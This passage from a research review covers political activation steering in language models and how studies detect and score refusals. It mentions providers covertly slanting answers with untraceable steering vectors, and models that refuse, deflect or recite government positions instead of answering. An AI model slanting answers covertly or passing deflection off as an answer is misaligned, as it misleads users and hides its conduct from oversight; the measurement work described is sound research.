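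In other tests, prompts worked better than vectors. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used labelled data to identify what each SAE feature stands for, which made SAE steering work much better than earlier studies had reported. The improved steering still did worse than prompting on AxBench, which tests whether a method can bring a given concept into a model's text. Neither comparison was about politics.

### Steering essays with lawmakers' voting records

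Kim and colleagues ran the most detailed early test of political steering. They asked each model for a statement by a given politician, began the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that", and recorded the activations. They then fitted one probe to each attention head, or 1,024 probes for Llama-2-7b-chat. The best probes ranked 552 US lawmakers in an order that correlated at about 0.85 with their DW-NOMINATE scores.

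When the team shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the best probe reached only about 0.15. Non-linear probes did no better overall, which supports the idea that a linear probe is enough to read ideology from these heads.

To check whether the models had simply memorised which politicians are conservative, the team applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts naming 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated with ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.798 for Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.764 for Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.720 for Vicuna-7b. This shows that the direction isn't specific to members of Congress, though the models may well have memorised the reputations of outlets such as Fox News too.

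The probes transferred less well to 411 political parties outside the United States, where the correlation for Llama-2 was 0.531. It was 0.845 for British parties and higher for those in Australia and New Zealand, but negative in some other countries. A vector built from American votes may therefore push a model in an unintended direction on subjects such as a coalition in a country with six main parties.

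For steering, the team added the probe weights back to the heads that predicted ideology best:

```
x' = x + α·σ·θ
```

Here x is a head's output, θ is the list of weights from its probe, and σ is the standard deviation of its activations, so each head gets a push in proportion to how much it normally varies. The strength α has the same role as c above, and positive values push in the conservative direction.

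The three models wrote essays on nine issues, including abortion, immigration, gun control and free speech. The team used seven steering strengths from −30 to 30 and six numbers of attention heads from 16 to 96, for a total of 3 × 9 × 7 × 6 = 1,134 essays. GPT-4o then rated the political slant of each essay on a seven-point scale.

With 64 or more heads, strength and slant correlated at 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. The vectors clearly affect slant, but much of its variation has other causes. Some of it must come from differences between the issues, because the correlations pool all nine. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion and least reliably on free speech and trust in science, perhaps because the range of opinions on those two is narrower.

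The sample essays show what "more conservative" means in practice. At α = 20, Llama-2 wrote that immigration should follow merit and a country's needs. On same-sex marriage, it first wrote that people should be able to marry someone of their choice regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. A rater could reasonably call this essay conservative, although a real conservative would be unlikely to write it.

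The team checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of ten Americans: three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans. Agreement was very high, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the check covered only 21 essays, all by Llama-2, the model that steering affected most. In the rating prompt printed in the paper, 7 means "strongly liberal", but in the results, high scores mean conservative. The team probably reversed the scale before the analysis, because the sample essays do move in the reported direction.

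The wording of the essay prompt limits the results more than any of this. It asks for a statement on an issue and then starts the model's reply:

```
Regarding [issue], I believe that
```

The model starts writing after the words "I believe that", which lead it toward an opinion and remove the easiest place to refuse. Neither "I can't take a position on political questions" nor "As an AI, I don't have beliefs" fits after those words. The model can still give a noncommittal answer. Without steering, Llama-2 continued the immigration essay by calling the issue complex and mentioning both immigrants' contributions and border security.

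The experiment therefore tests whether a vector can change the content of an opinion that the model is already giving, not whether it can make a model give an opinion when it would otherwise decline. Kim and colleagues didn't generate essays without the opening words or report a refusal rate, so their correlations don't show whether refusals would have been more common in one direction.

Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, without such an opening, about taxing the rich to provide for the poor, and looked at which words each late layer favoured. When they steered the model to the right, the late layers favoured "negative" until the last two, which favoured "subject", a token that could begin a reply like "This is a subjective question". Steering to the left strengthened the model's positive view. This is one prompt on one model, so it is at most a hint that a model's tendency to decline can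 survive steering.

### When the text breaks

Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers made open-ended answers worse, according to GPT-4 and human readers, so they used a limited range. Kim and colleagues kept theirs between −30 and 30 because, in all three models, fewer than 40 percent of essays were coherent beyond that range. At −50, Mistral's essay on abortion repeated "or are not able to work" over and over.

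The range of usable steering strengths can be narrow. Hu and colleagues steered Mistral-7B to the right and asked it whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. At a strength of 1.5 the answer was supportive but muddled, and at 2 it was an enthusiastic yes. At 2.5 the model produced "believe that support strongly believe that think also understand". An automatic rater might score this last reply as a success because its words suggest agreement.

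For this reason, studies that report a correlation between steering strength and political slant should also report text quality. Nadeem and colleagues found that their bias reduction peaked at a strength of 1.0 and then declined, which suggests that stronger steering doesn't reliably increase even the intended effect.

### When the vector does nothing, or the opposite

A vector can work well on average and still fail on many individual questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this with CAA on 40 sets of two-choice questions and two chat models. For each question, they measured the wanted answer's lead, which is its raw score minus the other answer's, at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They call the slope of the resulting line "steerability". For example, if the lead rises from 1 to 3 when the multiplier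 goes from 0 to 1, the slope is 2. A slope of zero means the vector has no effect, and a negative slope means the wanted answer's lead falls as the multiplier rises.

Every set of questions included some with negative slopes, meaning that the vector moved the answers in the wrong direction, and in several sets almost half the questions did this. Part of the reason was the answer's letter rather than the behaviour. On some sets the vectors worked better when the wanted answer was A, and on others when it was B, even though the team had shuffled the letters before computing the vectors. A political experiment with A or B answers could have the same problem, and an average would not show it.

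Steering can also shift the average response in the wrong direction. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues' vector for sycophancy slightly lowered the average probability of sycophantic answers, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Some of the test questions came from a set in which users describe their political views.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked in the activations for the cause of unreliable steering. On 36 sets of questions, CAA was more reliable when the pairs differed in similar directions and when the two sides were well separated along the vector. This makes sense, because if every pair differs in its own way, the average direction may fit none of them. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for some behaviours.

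Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the idea to six newer models and 38 datasets. They divided the squared distance between the two averages by the total spread within the two sides:

```
SNR = |v|² / (spread within side 1 + spread within side 2)
```

This ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76. It takes little computation, so researchers could use it to spot a poor vector before running a full experiment. The evidence is only correlational, and it comes from multiple-choice questions about personality, truthfulness and safety.

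These findings suggest that political steering depends heavily on the choice of contrasting texts. Matched statements on the same issue should give a cleaner vector than a collection of tweets from each party. The prompt also matters. Tan and colleagues found that vectors usually still worked when they changed the system or user prompt, but less well on average. The vectors carried over better when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts, so they may be less reliable for producing views that the model rarely expresses.

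In some of Tam's political examples, the output leaned the opposite way from the steering. Llama 3.1 8B, steered to the right, completed "Repealing Obamacare would" with a warning about higher costs for people with pre-existing conditions and a list of medical groups opposed to repeal. When steered to the left, it completed a sentence about packing the Supreme Court by having Barack Obama call the idea a "grave threat" to democracy.

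### When the vector carries more than politics

A steering vector contains whatever differs between the two sets of texts. In Tam's experiments, this seems to have included a tendency to quote political allies. Even at the lowest strength, steering to the right made the model attribute an attack on Medicare for All, including a specific tax figure, to a real Republican congressman. Tam could find no source for the quotation. Steering to the left similarly made the model invent statements by Democrats and public-health experts.

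The added vector may not be the only cause of the made-up quotations. When Tam instead removed the political direction from the activations (ablation), the model invented a newspaper byline for its answer on the Supreme Court. The published examples don't include completions from the unmodified model, so they don't show how many quotations it would have made up without steering.

Tam's follow-up gives another sign that the direction isn't purely political. It measured where 84 unfinished sentences fell along the direction in the chat model. The sentences covered subjects from abortion to the best way to cook a steak, and almost all fell on the Republican side, though the model's replies were neutral. Tam also searched the SAE for features with recognisable political content and found five, such as attacks on Joe Biden and advocacy of progressive laws. None was active in the chat model on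 any of the 84 prompts.

A single left–right vector can also mix different political ideas. Hu and colleagues built separate vectors for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the vector for economic equality, a left-wing idea, correlated at 0.85 with the one for state authority, which they class as right-wing. By layer 28 the correlation had fallen to −0.17. Steering toward economic equality at the early layer might therefore also make the model more authoritarian.

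Other side effects are unrelated to political content. Kim and colleagues found that essays on gun control and climate change were longer when they steered the model to the left. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an attempt to make a small model refuse harmful requests by turning up a feature. The model also refused more harmless requests, and its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell. The scores fell similarly when the team turned up an unrelated feature, so some of the damage came from the intervention itself.

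Steering can unintentionally change other behaviours, which *SteeringSafety* (2025) calls "entanglement". In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against social stereotypes suppressed them in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned ones it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Goyal and Daumé propose checking whether the model keeps its fluency and general abilities, whether closely related behaviours stay the same, and whether they still do when the inputs change. For political steering, those related behaviours would include how often the model refuses, because a vector that makes a model more conservative may also make it more willing to answer anything, and a score for slant alone would miss that change.

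### Who can use it

Activation steering requires access to the model's internals. Panickssery and colleagues ran Llama 2 on their own hardware and modified the code to save activations and change them during a reply. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, one whose weights people can download, and it takes little computing power. The team made a CAA vector in less than five minutes on a single graphics processor.

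With a closed model such as Claude, only the developer or someone it gives access to can add a vector, which leaves ordinary users with persona prompts. Independent comparisons of prompts and vectors therefore have to use open models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on which Kabir tried both.

Access to a model's activations also makes steering easier to conceal. A steering vector is a few thousand numbers that leave no trace in the conversation, whereas a persona prompt is readable text that a company can log, review or publish. Kim and colleagues warn that a provider could use a steering vector to slant a model's answers deliberately.

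## How refusals are detected and scored

Studies can report very different refusal rates from the same replies if they define refusals differently, detect them with different tools, or divide by different totals. Asking a model questions in different formats can also change the rate. These choices matter most when a study compares conservative and liberal requests, because an error that affects one side more than the other will look like political bias.

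### What counts as a refusal

Explicit refusals, such as "I can't take a position on political questions", are easy to detect, but a model can also fail to do a task without saying so. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 replies to harmful requests from 16 models and checked whether each one delivered what the user wanted. They ignored what the model claimed to be doing, because some replies announce a refusal and then answer anyway, while others promise an answer and don't give one.

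Their scheme also records the reason stated in a refusal, which may not be the real cause. "I have no personal opinions" counts as claiming a lack of ability, and "my guidelines don't allow this" counts as citing a rule.

In 2 percent of cases, Li and colleagues received only an error message showing that a safety filter had blocked the request. Such a filter can run outside the model, so a study of how well a model takes on a political role should count these blocks separately from the model's own refusals, even though they look like blunt refusals to a user.

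Both-sides answers are harder to classify. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, September 2026), a study of six chat systems, classifies them by whether the model presents a view as its own. It scores "I think both sides have real merit" as a position near the middle of the scale, and "I can't take sides, but here is what each side argues" as a refusal. Timoneda notes that earlier studies, including the one by Fu and colleagues, counted only explicit refusals, which are rare. This probably explains much of why refusal rates were only a few percent in Fu and colleagues' role-play runs but above 75 percent on abortion for most of Timoneda's systems.

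Some political refusals change the subject, leave out key facts or recite the government's position, without an apology or a list of arguments. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) studied Chinese models that refuse in these ways. In one example, Qwen3-Next praises the "healthy, positive" internet environment that the Chinese government encourages. The reply is fluent and on a related topic, but it doesn't answer the question.

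Studies also differ in how they treat broken text. The judge prompt in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) counts empty replies and gibberish as refusals, and Kabir's "null" label covers any reply without an answer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) excluded such output when checking its refusal labels against human ones. This choice can determine the result in activation steering, because a strong vector may produce gibberish that a study then reports as a rise in refusals.

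Here is how two of these rules would probably treat replies to the earlier question about taxing the wealthy:

| Reply | Kabir (A or B required) | Timoneda |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't take a position on this." | Null | Refusal |
| "Supporters say one thing, critics another." | Null | Refusal |
| "I think both sides have a point." | Null | Position, near the midpoint |
| "No no the taxes the" | Null | No label fits |

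### Phrase lists, judge models and human raters

The simplest way to find refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, tested a widely used list of 31 phrases on 200 replies that two people had labelled. Of the replies the list flagged, 93 percent were refusals. But it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly those worded indirectly. The list therefore gave a refusal rate of 28.5 percent, compared with 47 percent from the human labels.

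Phrase lists can also overcount refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) searched replies to cybersecurity requests for patterns such as "I can't help". This method found more refusals than human raters did and agreed with the raters' majority on only 80 percent of replies. A pattern that matches anywhere in a reply will flag an answer that declines one detail but supplies the rest.

These errors can bias political comparisons because models may word their refusals differently for each side. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 conservative requests with a blunt "I cannot" and deflects 40 of 100 liberal requests by changing the subject. If a phrase list catches 90 percent of the blunt refusals and 30 percent of the deflections, the study will report 36 refusals for conservative requests and 12 for liberal ones, although the model refused 40 of each.

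Many newer studies use a judge model, a language model that reads each reply and labels it. On the biosecurity replies, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 94 percent of the time, compared with 77.5 percent for the phrase list. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap on another set of prompts, with 96.3 percent for WildGuard, a classifier trained for the task, and 90 percent for phrase matching. Those figures cover only replies on which the human raters agreed with one another, so they leave out the hardest cases.

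Judge models sometimes label a reply a refusal when people don't. Political answers often include disclaimers, which can make them easy to mistake for refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, a panel of three judge models matched the human majority on 45 of 50 replies, and all five errors were answers that the panel had labelled refusals. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) used a small Gemma model to label replies to survey questions about social values. To guard against mislabelled refusals, they repeated their main comparison without the replies that a separate, human-validated screen had flagged.

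García-Ferrero and colleagues sample several responses to each prompt and have a judge score each one from −1 (an answer) to +1 (a refusal). They then average the scores, giving more weight to responses the model was more likely to produce. If four responses are equally likely, and three are refusals and one is an answer, the prompt scores (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The average reflects how often the model refuses a given question, which a yes-or-no label or a single reply can't show.

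Human raters are the standard for judging these tools, but they don't always agree either. The two raters in the biosecurity study gave the same label to 90.5 percent of replies, and pairs of raters in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* agreed on 82 to 90 percent. Many of the disputed replies comply in part. A gap of two or three points between conservative and liberal refusal rates is therefore smaller than the usual disagreement between two raters, although a large enough sample could still establish it if labeling errors affect both groups equally.

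### How the question format changes the count

A questionnaire with no option to decline can hide a model's reluctance. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still requires models to rate 62 political statements on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, let models respond to 105 political statements in their own words. A second model sorted each reply into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". ChatGPT 3.5 avoided taking a stance in 92.6 percent of its replies, and a small Llama 3.2 model did so in 55 percent. A forced scale, which has no option to decline, would have recorded all of those replies as opinions.

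Adding a middle option doesn't solve the problem, because a model that picks "neutral" might be expressing a moderate view or avoiding the question. Wachter and colleagues cite research on human surveys that found such options ambiguous, and they argue that "maybe" differs from an explicit choice not to answer.

Some studies never let the model write a reply. They compare the probabilities it gives to the answer letters as its first token and record the most likely letter. This fails when the model is about to write something else. Suppose the probabilities for the first token are:

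```
"I"  0.80     "B"  0.05     "A"  0.03     "C"  0.02     all others  0.10
```

A researcher who compares only the probabilities of the letters will record B, even though the model would most likely have started its answer with "I" and perhaps continued "cannot express an opinion on this."

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model's most likely answer letter differs from the answer in its written reply. It tested six models from 2023 on 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys. Each question appeared ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and "Refused" was one of the options.

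In Llama-2-7b-chat, the letter and the written answer differed in up to 66 percent of cases, and the model refused up to 51.4 percent of the questions. Refusals caused much, but not all, of the mismatch. The 70-billion-parameter version refused less than 10 percent of the time, and its mismatch rate was as low as 13 percent. These models are now old, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The measurement problem remains, however, wherever researchers read probabilities instead of text, as in the main experiment of *Navigating the digital spectrum*.

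Stricter instructions generally lowered the refusal rate. Most of the models refused most often when told only to select an option, and less often when also told to answer with a single letter. When the prompt included the sample answer "Answer: C", the first-token method recorded C for about 85 percent of Llama-2-70b-chat's answers, compared with 32 percent under the strictest instruction without a sample. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

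Repeating a question can change the measured refusal rate as much as rewording it. Timoneda asked each system whether Catalonia should be independent, then pressed it twice for a direct answer. DeepSeek took a position 19 percent of the time at first, 95 percent after one press and 97 percent after the second. Mistral's rate rose from 1 to 13 to 61 percent. Scoring only the first answers would have suggested that both models usually refuse.

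### What happens to refusals in the total

Suppose a model receives 100 questions in a conservative role. It refuses 40, gives a liberal answer to 45 and a conservative answer to 15. On a scale where 0 is liberal and 10 is conservative, a researcher could summarise this in four ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative share of all replies | 15 / 100 | 15% |
| Conservative share of answers | 15 / 60 | 25% |
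| Average position, refusals left out | (45 × 0 + 15 × 10) / 60 | 2.5 |
| Average position, refusals scored at 5 | (45 × 0 + 15 × 10 + 40 × 5) / 100 | 3.5 |

The 15 percent figure shows how often a user who asks for a conservative answer gets one. The 25 percent figure is the conservative share of the answers the model does give. Scoring refusals at the midpoint is hard to justify for role-play, since the user asked for a conservative persona and received no answer. It also gives this model the same 3.5 average as one that never refuses and gives 65 liberal and 35 conservative answers.

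The choice can even make a failed attempt at steering look successful. Suppose the same model, with no role, gives 85 liberal answers, 15 conservative ones and no refusals. Adding the role replaces 40 of the liberal answers with refusals but adds no conservative ones. The conservative share of answers still rises from 15 to 25 percent, and the midpoint average rises from 1.5 to 3.5.

When refusals are excluded, published scores can be based on very few answers. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) left refusals and technical errors out of nearly all of its bias measures to keep them from distorting the total. DeepSeek Chat, one of its six models, answered only 12.7 percent of the time, and those answers may not resemble what it would have said in the remaining cases.

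### An audit that scores refusals both ways

Timoneda shows how much the treatment of refusals can change a result. The study tests how models adapt to the user rather than how they role-play, but the scoring problem is the same. It covers GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on five topics: abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza.

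In each scripted conversation, the user sends seven short messages that reveal a view on the topic without naming a party. On abortion there are five kinds of user, from one who calls it murder and wants a total ban to one who wants it "legal, full stop". The user then asks "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer. In a control condition, the user asks the question without first revealing a view. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for every combination of system, topic and user, for a total of 7,500 conversations and 22,500 answers to the main questions. Timoneda publicly registered the design and main measures before collecting data.

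GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged every answer. They first categorized it as taking a position, refusing, or stating one side as plain fact. If it didn't refuse, they scored its stance from 0 to 10. On abortion, 10 means legal in all cases. The judges agreed on the category for 93.9 percent of answers, and Timoneda excluded the answers they disagreed on from the stance analysis.

The main measure is a slope, the number of points a system's answers move toward the user's side for each step along the five kinds of user. Timoneda calculated it once excluding refusals and once scoring every refusal as 5.

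| System | Abortion: refused | Slope, answers only | Slope, refusals at 5 | Catalonia: refused | Slope, answers only | Slope, refusals at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Claude | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 96% | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Grok | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 | 70% | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 | 35% | 2.25 | 1.57 |
| Mistral | 78% | 0.43 | 0.20 | 75% | 1.25 | 0.29 |
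| Gemma | 100% | – | – | 100% | – | – |

When DeepSeek answers questions about abortion, it adapts to the user more than any other system, with a slope of 1.53. With refusals scored at 5, its slope falls to 0.36, and it appears to adapt only half as much as GPT. A drop of about this size is expected if about three-quarters of DeepSeek's scores are fixed at 5 whoever is asking, because a quarter of 1.53 is about 0.38. GPT's slope barely changes because GPT rarely refuses.

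Scoring refusals at the midpoint can leave the slope unchanged or even increase it. Grok's slope on Catalonia stays the same because Grok mostly refused pro-independence users, and its answers to other users were almost all unionist. The refusals therefore raise the average for pro-independence users, which looks like agreement with them. On climate change, Gemma's slope rises from 0.20 to 0.69 for a similar reason. Gemma accepted the scientific consensus whenever it answered but often refused sceptics, and scoring each refusal as 5 makes Gemma appear to have moved toward their view.

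Scoring refusals at the midpoint can also hide a change between versions. With refusals scored as 5, Grok 3 averages 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72. With refusals excluded, however, Grok 3's answers to strongly liberal users scored 9.2, while Grok 4.3's never averaged above 4.7.

Refusals were rare on the other topics. No system refused more than 1 percent of the questions about Nazism, and only Gemma refused a noticeable share of those about climate change (16 percent). Four of the six systems refused at most 2 percent of the questions about pizza.

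Some refusal rates depend on the judges. Grok's rate on Catalonia is 62 percent when GPT-5.5 is the only judge and 72 percent when Claude is. The most extreme case is DeepSeek on pizza when the user has revealed no preference, where the refusal rate is 90 percent among answers on which the judges agree but 18 percent when GPT-5.5 is the only judge. The judges disagreed about whether a joking non-answer expresses a view. The main slopes on abortion stay positive and statistically significant under either judge, which is reassuring because both judges are also among the systems tested.

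A judge that reads an answer without the conversation can also misjudge very short answers. Many systems answered only "Yes" to the final question, which asked whether Nazism was evil. Often one judge scored this as 5 and the other as 0, so some of the strongest possible condemnations averaged 2.5. Timoneda later corrected these scores, but the same problem could affect any study that asks for very short answers.

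The human check is more limited, covering 700 answers about abortion that Timoneda personally scored, all from a pilot with an earlier GPT model. The judges had excluded 555 of these as refusals or disputed cases. Timoneda had given 347 of the excluded answers a 5, but 203 a 6 and five a 7, so a human reader saw more than a third of them as leaning slightly toward legality. An answer that presents both sides can evidently still favor one, which is another reason to be careful about treating refusals as neutral.

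### Bounds for the missing answers

If refusals are left out and a system answers one kind of user much more often than another, the answers that remain may not be comparable. Claude answered strongly conservative users on abortion 35 percent of the time and strongly liberal users only 5 percent of the time. It therefore answered some conservative users in conversations where it would have refused a liberal user, and those extra answers could be unusual.

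Lee bounds, a method the economist David Lee published in 2009, deal with this by removing the extra answers. Nobody knows which answers are extra, so the researcher calculates the result once with the highest answers removed and once with the lowest removed, and sees how far it moves.

Suppose a system has 100 conversations with each kind of user. It answers four conservative users, with scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and two liberal users, with an average score of 7. Two of the conservative answers are extra, meaning the system would have refused if the user had been liberal. If the extra answers are the two with the highest scores, the other two average 1.5 and the gap between the groups is 5.5 points. If they are the two with the lowest scores, the other two average 4.5 and the gap is 2.5 points. The true gap, for conversations that would get an answer from either kind of user's prompt, lies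 between 2.5 and 5.5 points.

Timoneda applied this to the difference between the answers on abortion given to strongly liberal and strongly conservative users. The worst-case column was calculated by giving every refused reply the value that would change the result most, without assuming anything about who gets an answer.

| System | Extra answers removed | Lee bounds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
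| GPT | 15% | 3.53 to 3.66 | 1.47 to 4.89 |
| Claude | 86% | −0.43 to 4.57 | −7.95 to 8.13 |
| Grok | 42% | 3.32 to 4.61 | −7.67 to 8.58 |
| DeepSeek | 40% | 7.77 to 8.39 | −6.26 to 9.51 |
| Mistral | 70% | 1.15 to 2.19 | −7.11 to 8.88 |

Claude's bounds include zero, so its few answers don't establish that it changes its position to suit the user, although they do show that it answers some users more than others. For the other four systems, the bounds exclude zero, which supports the finding that they adapt. This finding assumes that switching the user from one side to the other only adds answers and never removes any. That is plausible when one group gets far more answers, but it can't be checked directly because no one can observe the same conversation with both users. The finding also applies only to conversations in which the model would answer both users, which excludes about five in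 six for DeepSeek.

### Placing a respondent who skips questions

Political scientists face a similar problem with legislators who miss votes. A simple percentage treats every vote alike, so a legislator who turns up only for easy conservative votes would look very conservative. Item response models avoid this by estimating the questions and the respondents together:

```
P(conservative answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αθ − β))
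```

Here θ is the respondent's position, or ideal point. Each question has a β, which is higher when only firm conservatives give the conservative answer, and an α, which measures how sharply the question separates the two sides.

Suppose two questions both have α = 1, but the first has β = −1 and the second has β = 2. A respondent at the centre (θ = 0) has a 73 percent chance of giving the conservative answer to the first question and a 12 percent chance on the second. If a chat model gives the conservative answer to the first question and refuses the second, its raw score is 100 percent conservative. An item response model would move its estimated position only a little to the right, with a wide margin of error, because a centrist would probably have answered the first question the same way.

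Kabir used a model of this kind, called IDEAL, to estimate the political positions of two chat models under different prompts and steering vectors, and writes that it can handle Llama's selective refusals. But the published formula has only two outcomes and no term for refusals, so refused questions are presumably left out of the calculation. Leaving them out works if refusals are unrelated to the answers the model would have given. If a model in a conservative role answers conservatively on taxes but refuses on abortion, where it would have sounded liberal, the estimate will place it too far to the right.

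Kabir checked the method against established scores for legislators and found that it needed three politicians with fixed positions to give stable results in two dimensions. The check is good evidence that the method can recover positions from voting records, but it doesn't show that the method works when a chat model refuses the questions that are hardest to answer in character.

Other statistical models treat the decision to answer as information. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) estimates each person's hidden tendency to respond from which questions they skip. *Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (2026) describes item response trees, which break a reply into a sequence of decisions. For a political question, these could be whether to answer, which side to take, and how strongly to support it.

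Wachter and colleagues score language models in two stages. The first estimates how likely a model is to avoid each statement, and the second estimates its political position from the remaining replies. This gives avoidance and ideology separate scores, so refusals aren't counted as moderate opinions. But the second stage doesn't fill in missing answers, so its estimate for ChatGPT 3.5 uses about 7 percent of the model's replies.

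## Prompts and vectors tried on the same two models

Few experiments have tried persona prompts and steering vectors on the same models with the same political questions. *Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) did so with two chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. The study first appeared in August 2025, and its third version, from June 2026, is titled *When Models Refuse*. Both models gave mostly liberal answers by default. Gemma gave more conservative answers under either method. Llama was harder to steer and gave more null replies, meaning refusals or replies with no usable answer.

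### Nine versions of each question

Each of the 1,000 questions offers two answers, one of them labelled liberal. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to sort the questions by topic. Gemini classified each question ten times, with the topics listed in a new order each time, and the team kept the most frequent result. The paper mentions 12 topics, but its table lists 13. The team set aside 126 questions for testing, with at least three from each topic, and used the other 874 to build steering vectors.

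The prompt experiment tested every combination of three roles (no role, the liberal persona or the conservative persona) and three argument settings (no arguments, liberal ones or conservative ones). Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family as one of the models under test, wrote at least five arguments for each side of every test question. A liberal answer counted as 1 and a conservative answer as 0.

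For each of the nine conditions, the 2025 paper reports a consistency score:

```
consistency = 1 − 4 × variance = (1 − 2p)²
```

Here p is the liberal share of the answers. The second form holds if the variance covers all the scored answers in a condition, which is the natural reading of the paper. A score of 1 then means that every answer fell on the same side, and 0 means an even split. The formula also works backwards, so each score implies a split, although it doesn't show which side had the majority:

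| Role | Arguments | Gemma: score | Gemma: implied split | Llama: score | Llama: implied split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.76 | 94–6 | 0.82 | 95–5 |
| None | Liberal | 0.60 | 89–11 | 0.94 | 98–2 |
| None | Conservative | 0.00 | 50–50 | 0.01 | 55–45 |
| Liberal | None | 1.00 | 100–0 | 1.00 | 100–0 |
| Liberal | Liberal | 0.60 | 89–11 | 1.00 | 100–0 |
| Liberal | Conservative | 0.63 | 90–10 | 0.57 | 88–12 |
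| Conservative | None | 0.53 | 86–14 | 0.76 | 94–6 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 0.08 | 64–36 | 0.00 | 50–50 |
| Conservative | Conservative | 0.25 | 75–25 | 0.28 | 76–24 |

Conservative arguments alone brought both models close to an even split. Kabir and colleagues report that the conservative role had a larger effect, so most answers under that role were presumably conservative. If so, the conservative share was about 86 percent for Gemma and 94 percent for Llama, excluding null replies.

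Both models were easier to argue out of the conservative role, which is further from their default, than out of the liberal one. When they played a liberal, conservative arguments changed only about one in ten answers. When they played a conservative, liberal arguments left Llama's answers evenly split and Gemma's close to evenly split.

The team interprets the lower scores in the conservative conditions as a sign that the models represent conservative positions less stably. A simpler explanation is that both models start out almost entirely liberal, so shifting them partway toward conservative answers brings them closer to an even split, which lowers the score. A model that gave conservative answers to the same half of the questions every time would score 0 despite its consistency.

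Unexpectedly, adding conservative arguments to the conservative role made both models' answers less uniform, and adding liberal arguments to the liberal role did the same to Gemma's. Some of the generated arguments may not have favoured the side they were meant to support, or the longer prompt may have weakened the persona.

### Null replies by topic

Kabir and colleagues write that Llama often refuses to answer as a conservative, particularly on contentious social topics. Their chart gives one rate of null replies for each of nine topics, and these rates appear to be Llama's. The number of test questions below is an estimate, assuming proportional sampling with a minimum of three per topic.

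| Topic | Null replies, Llama | Test questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ rights | 22% | 6 |
| Traditional values and gender roles | 16% | 6 |
| Abortion | 6% | 5 |
| Social equality and civil rights | 4% | 20 |
| Military spending | 4% | 3 |
| Immigration and refugees | 4% | 3 |
| Climate and environment | 2% | 7 |
| Healthcare | 1% | 9 |
| Social welfare and poverty | 0% | 38 |

Only two topics have high rates, and each probably has only about six questions, so one or two unusually sensitive questions could account for much of the 22 percent. The average is about 3 percent when topics are weighted by their number of questions and those missing from the chart are counted as zero.

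That average may understate how often Llama refused in the conservative role, because the chart's caption doesn't list the conditions it covers. If the average pools all nine conditions and the null replies came only from the three conservative ones, the rates in those three would be roughly three times as high, or about two-thirds of replies on LGBTQ+ rights. A table of null rates by condition would show how often a request for a conservative voice fails.

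### The same models with vectors

For activation steering, the team first built a CAA vector for each layer from the 874 training questions and tried multipliers of 1 and −1. Positive multipliers steer toward liberal answers in this study. The vectors worked best at layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 20 of 42 in Gemma.

Across the sweep, the probability of a liberal answer ranged from about 96 down to 80 percent in Llama, and from nearly 100 down to 45 percent in Gemma. So at −1, Llama still mostly gave liberal answers, and Gemma was only slightly more likely to give a conservative answer than a liberal one. If the splits implied by the consistency scores are right, the conservative persona moved both models much further than the vector did.

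The team then steered only toward conservative answers, with multipliers from 0 to −5, and ran each setting five times. They tested both CAA and Steering Target Atoms, which builds a vector from selected SAE features, with and without arguments in the prompt. As steering grew stronger, Gemma gave steadily more conservative answers, while Llama mostly gave more null replies.

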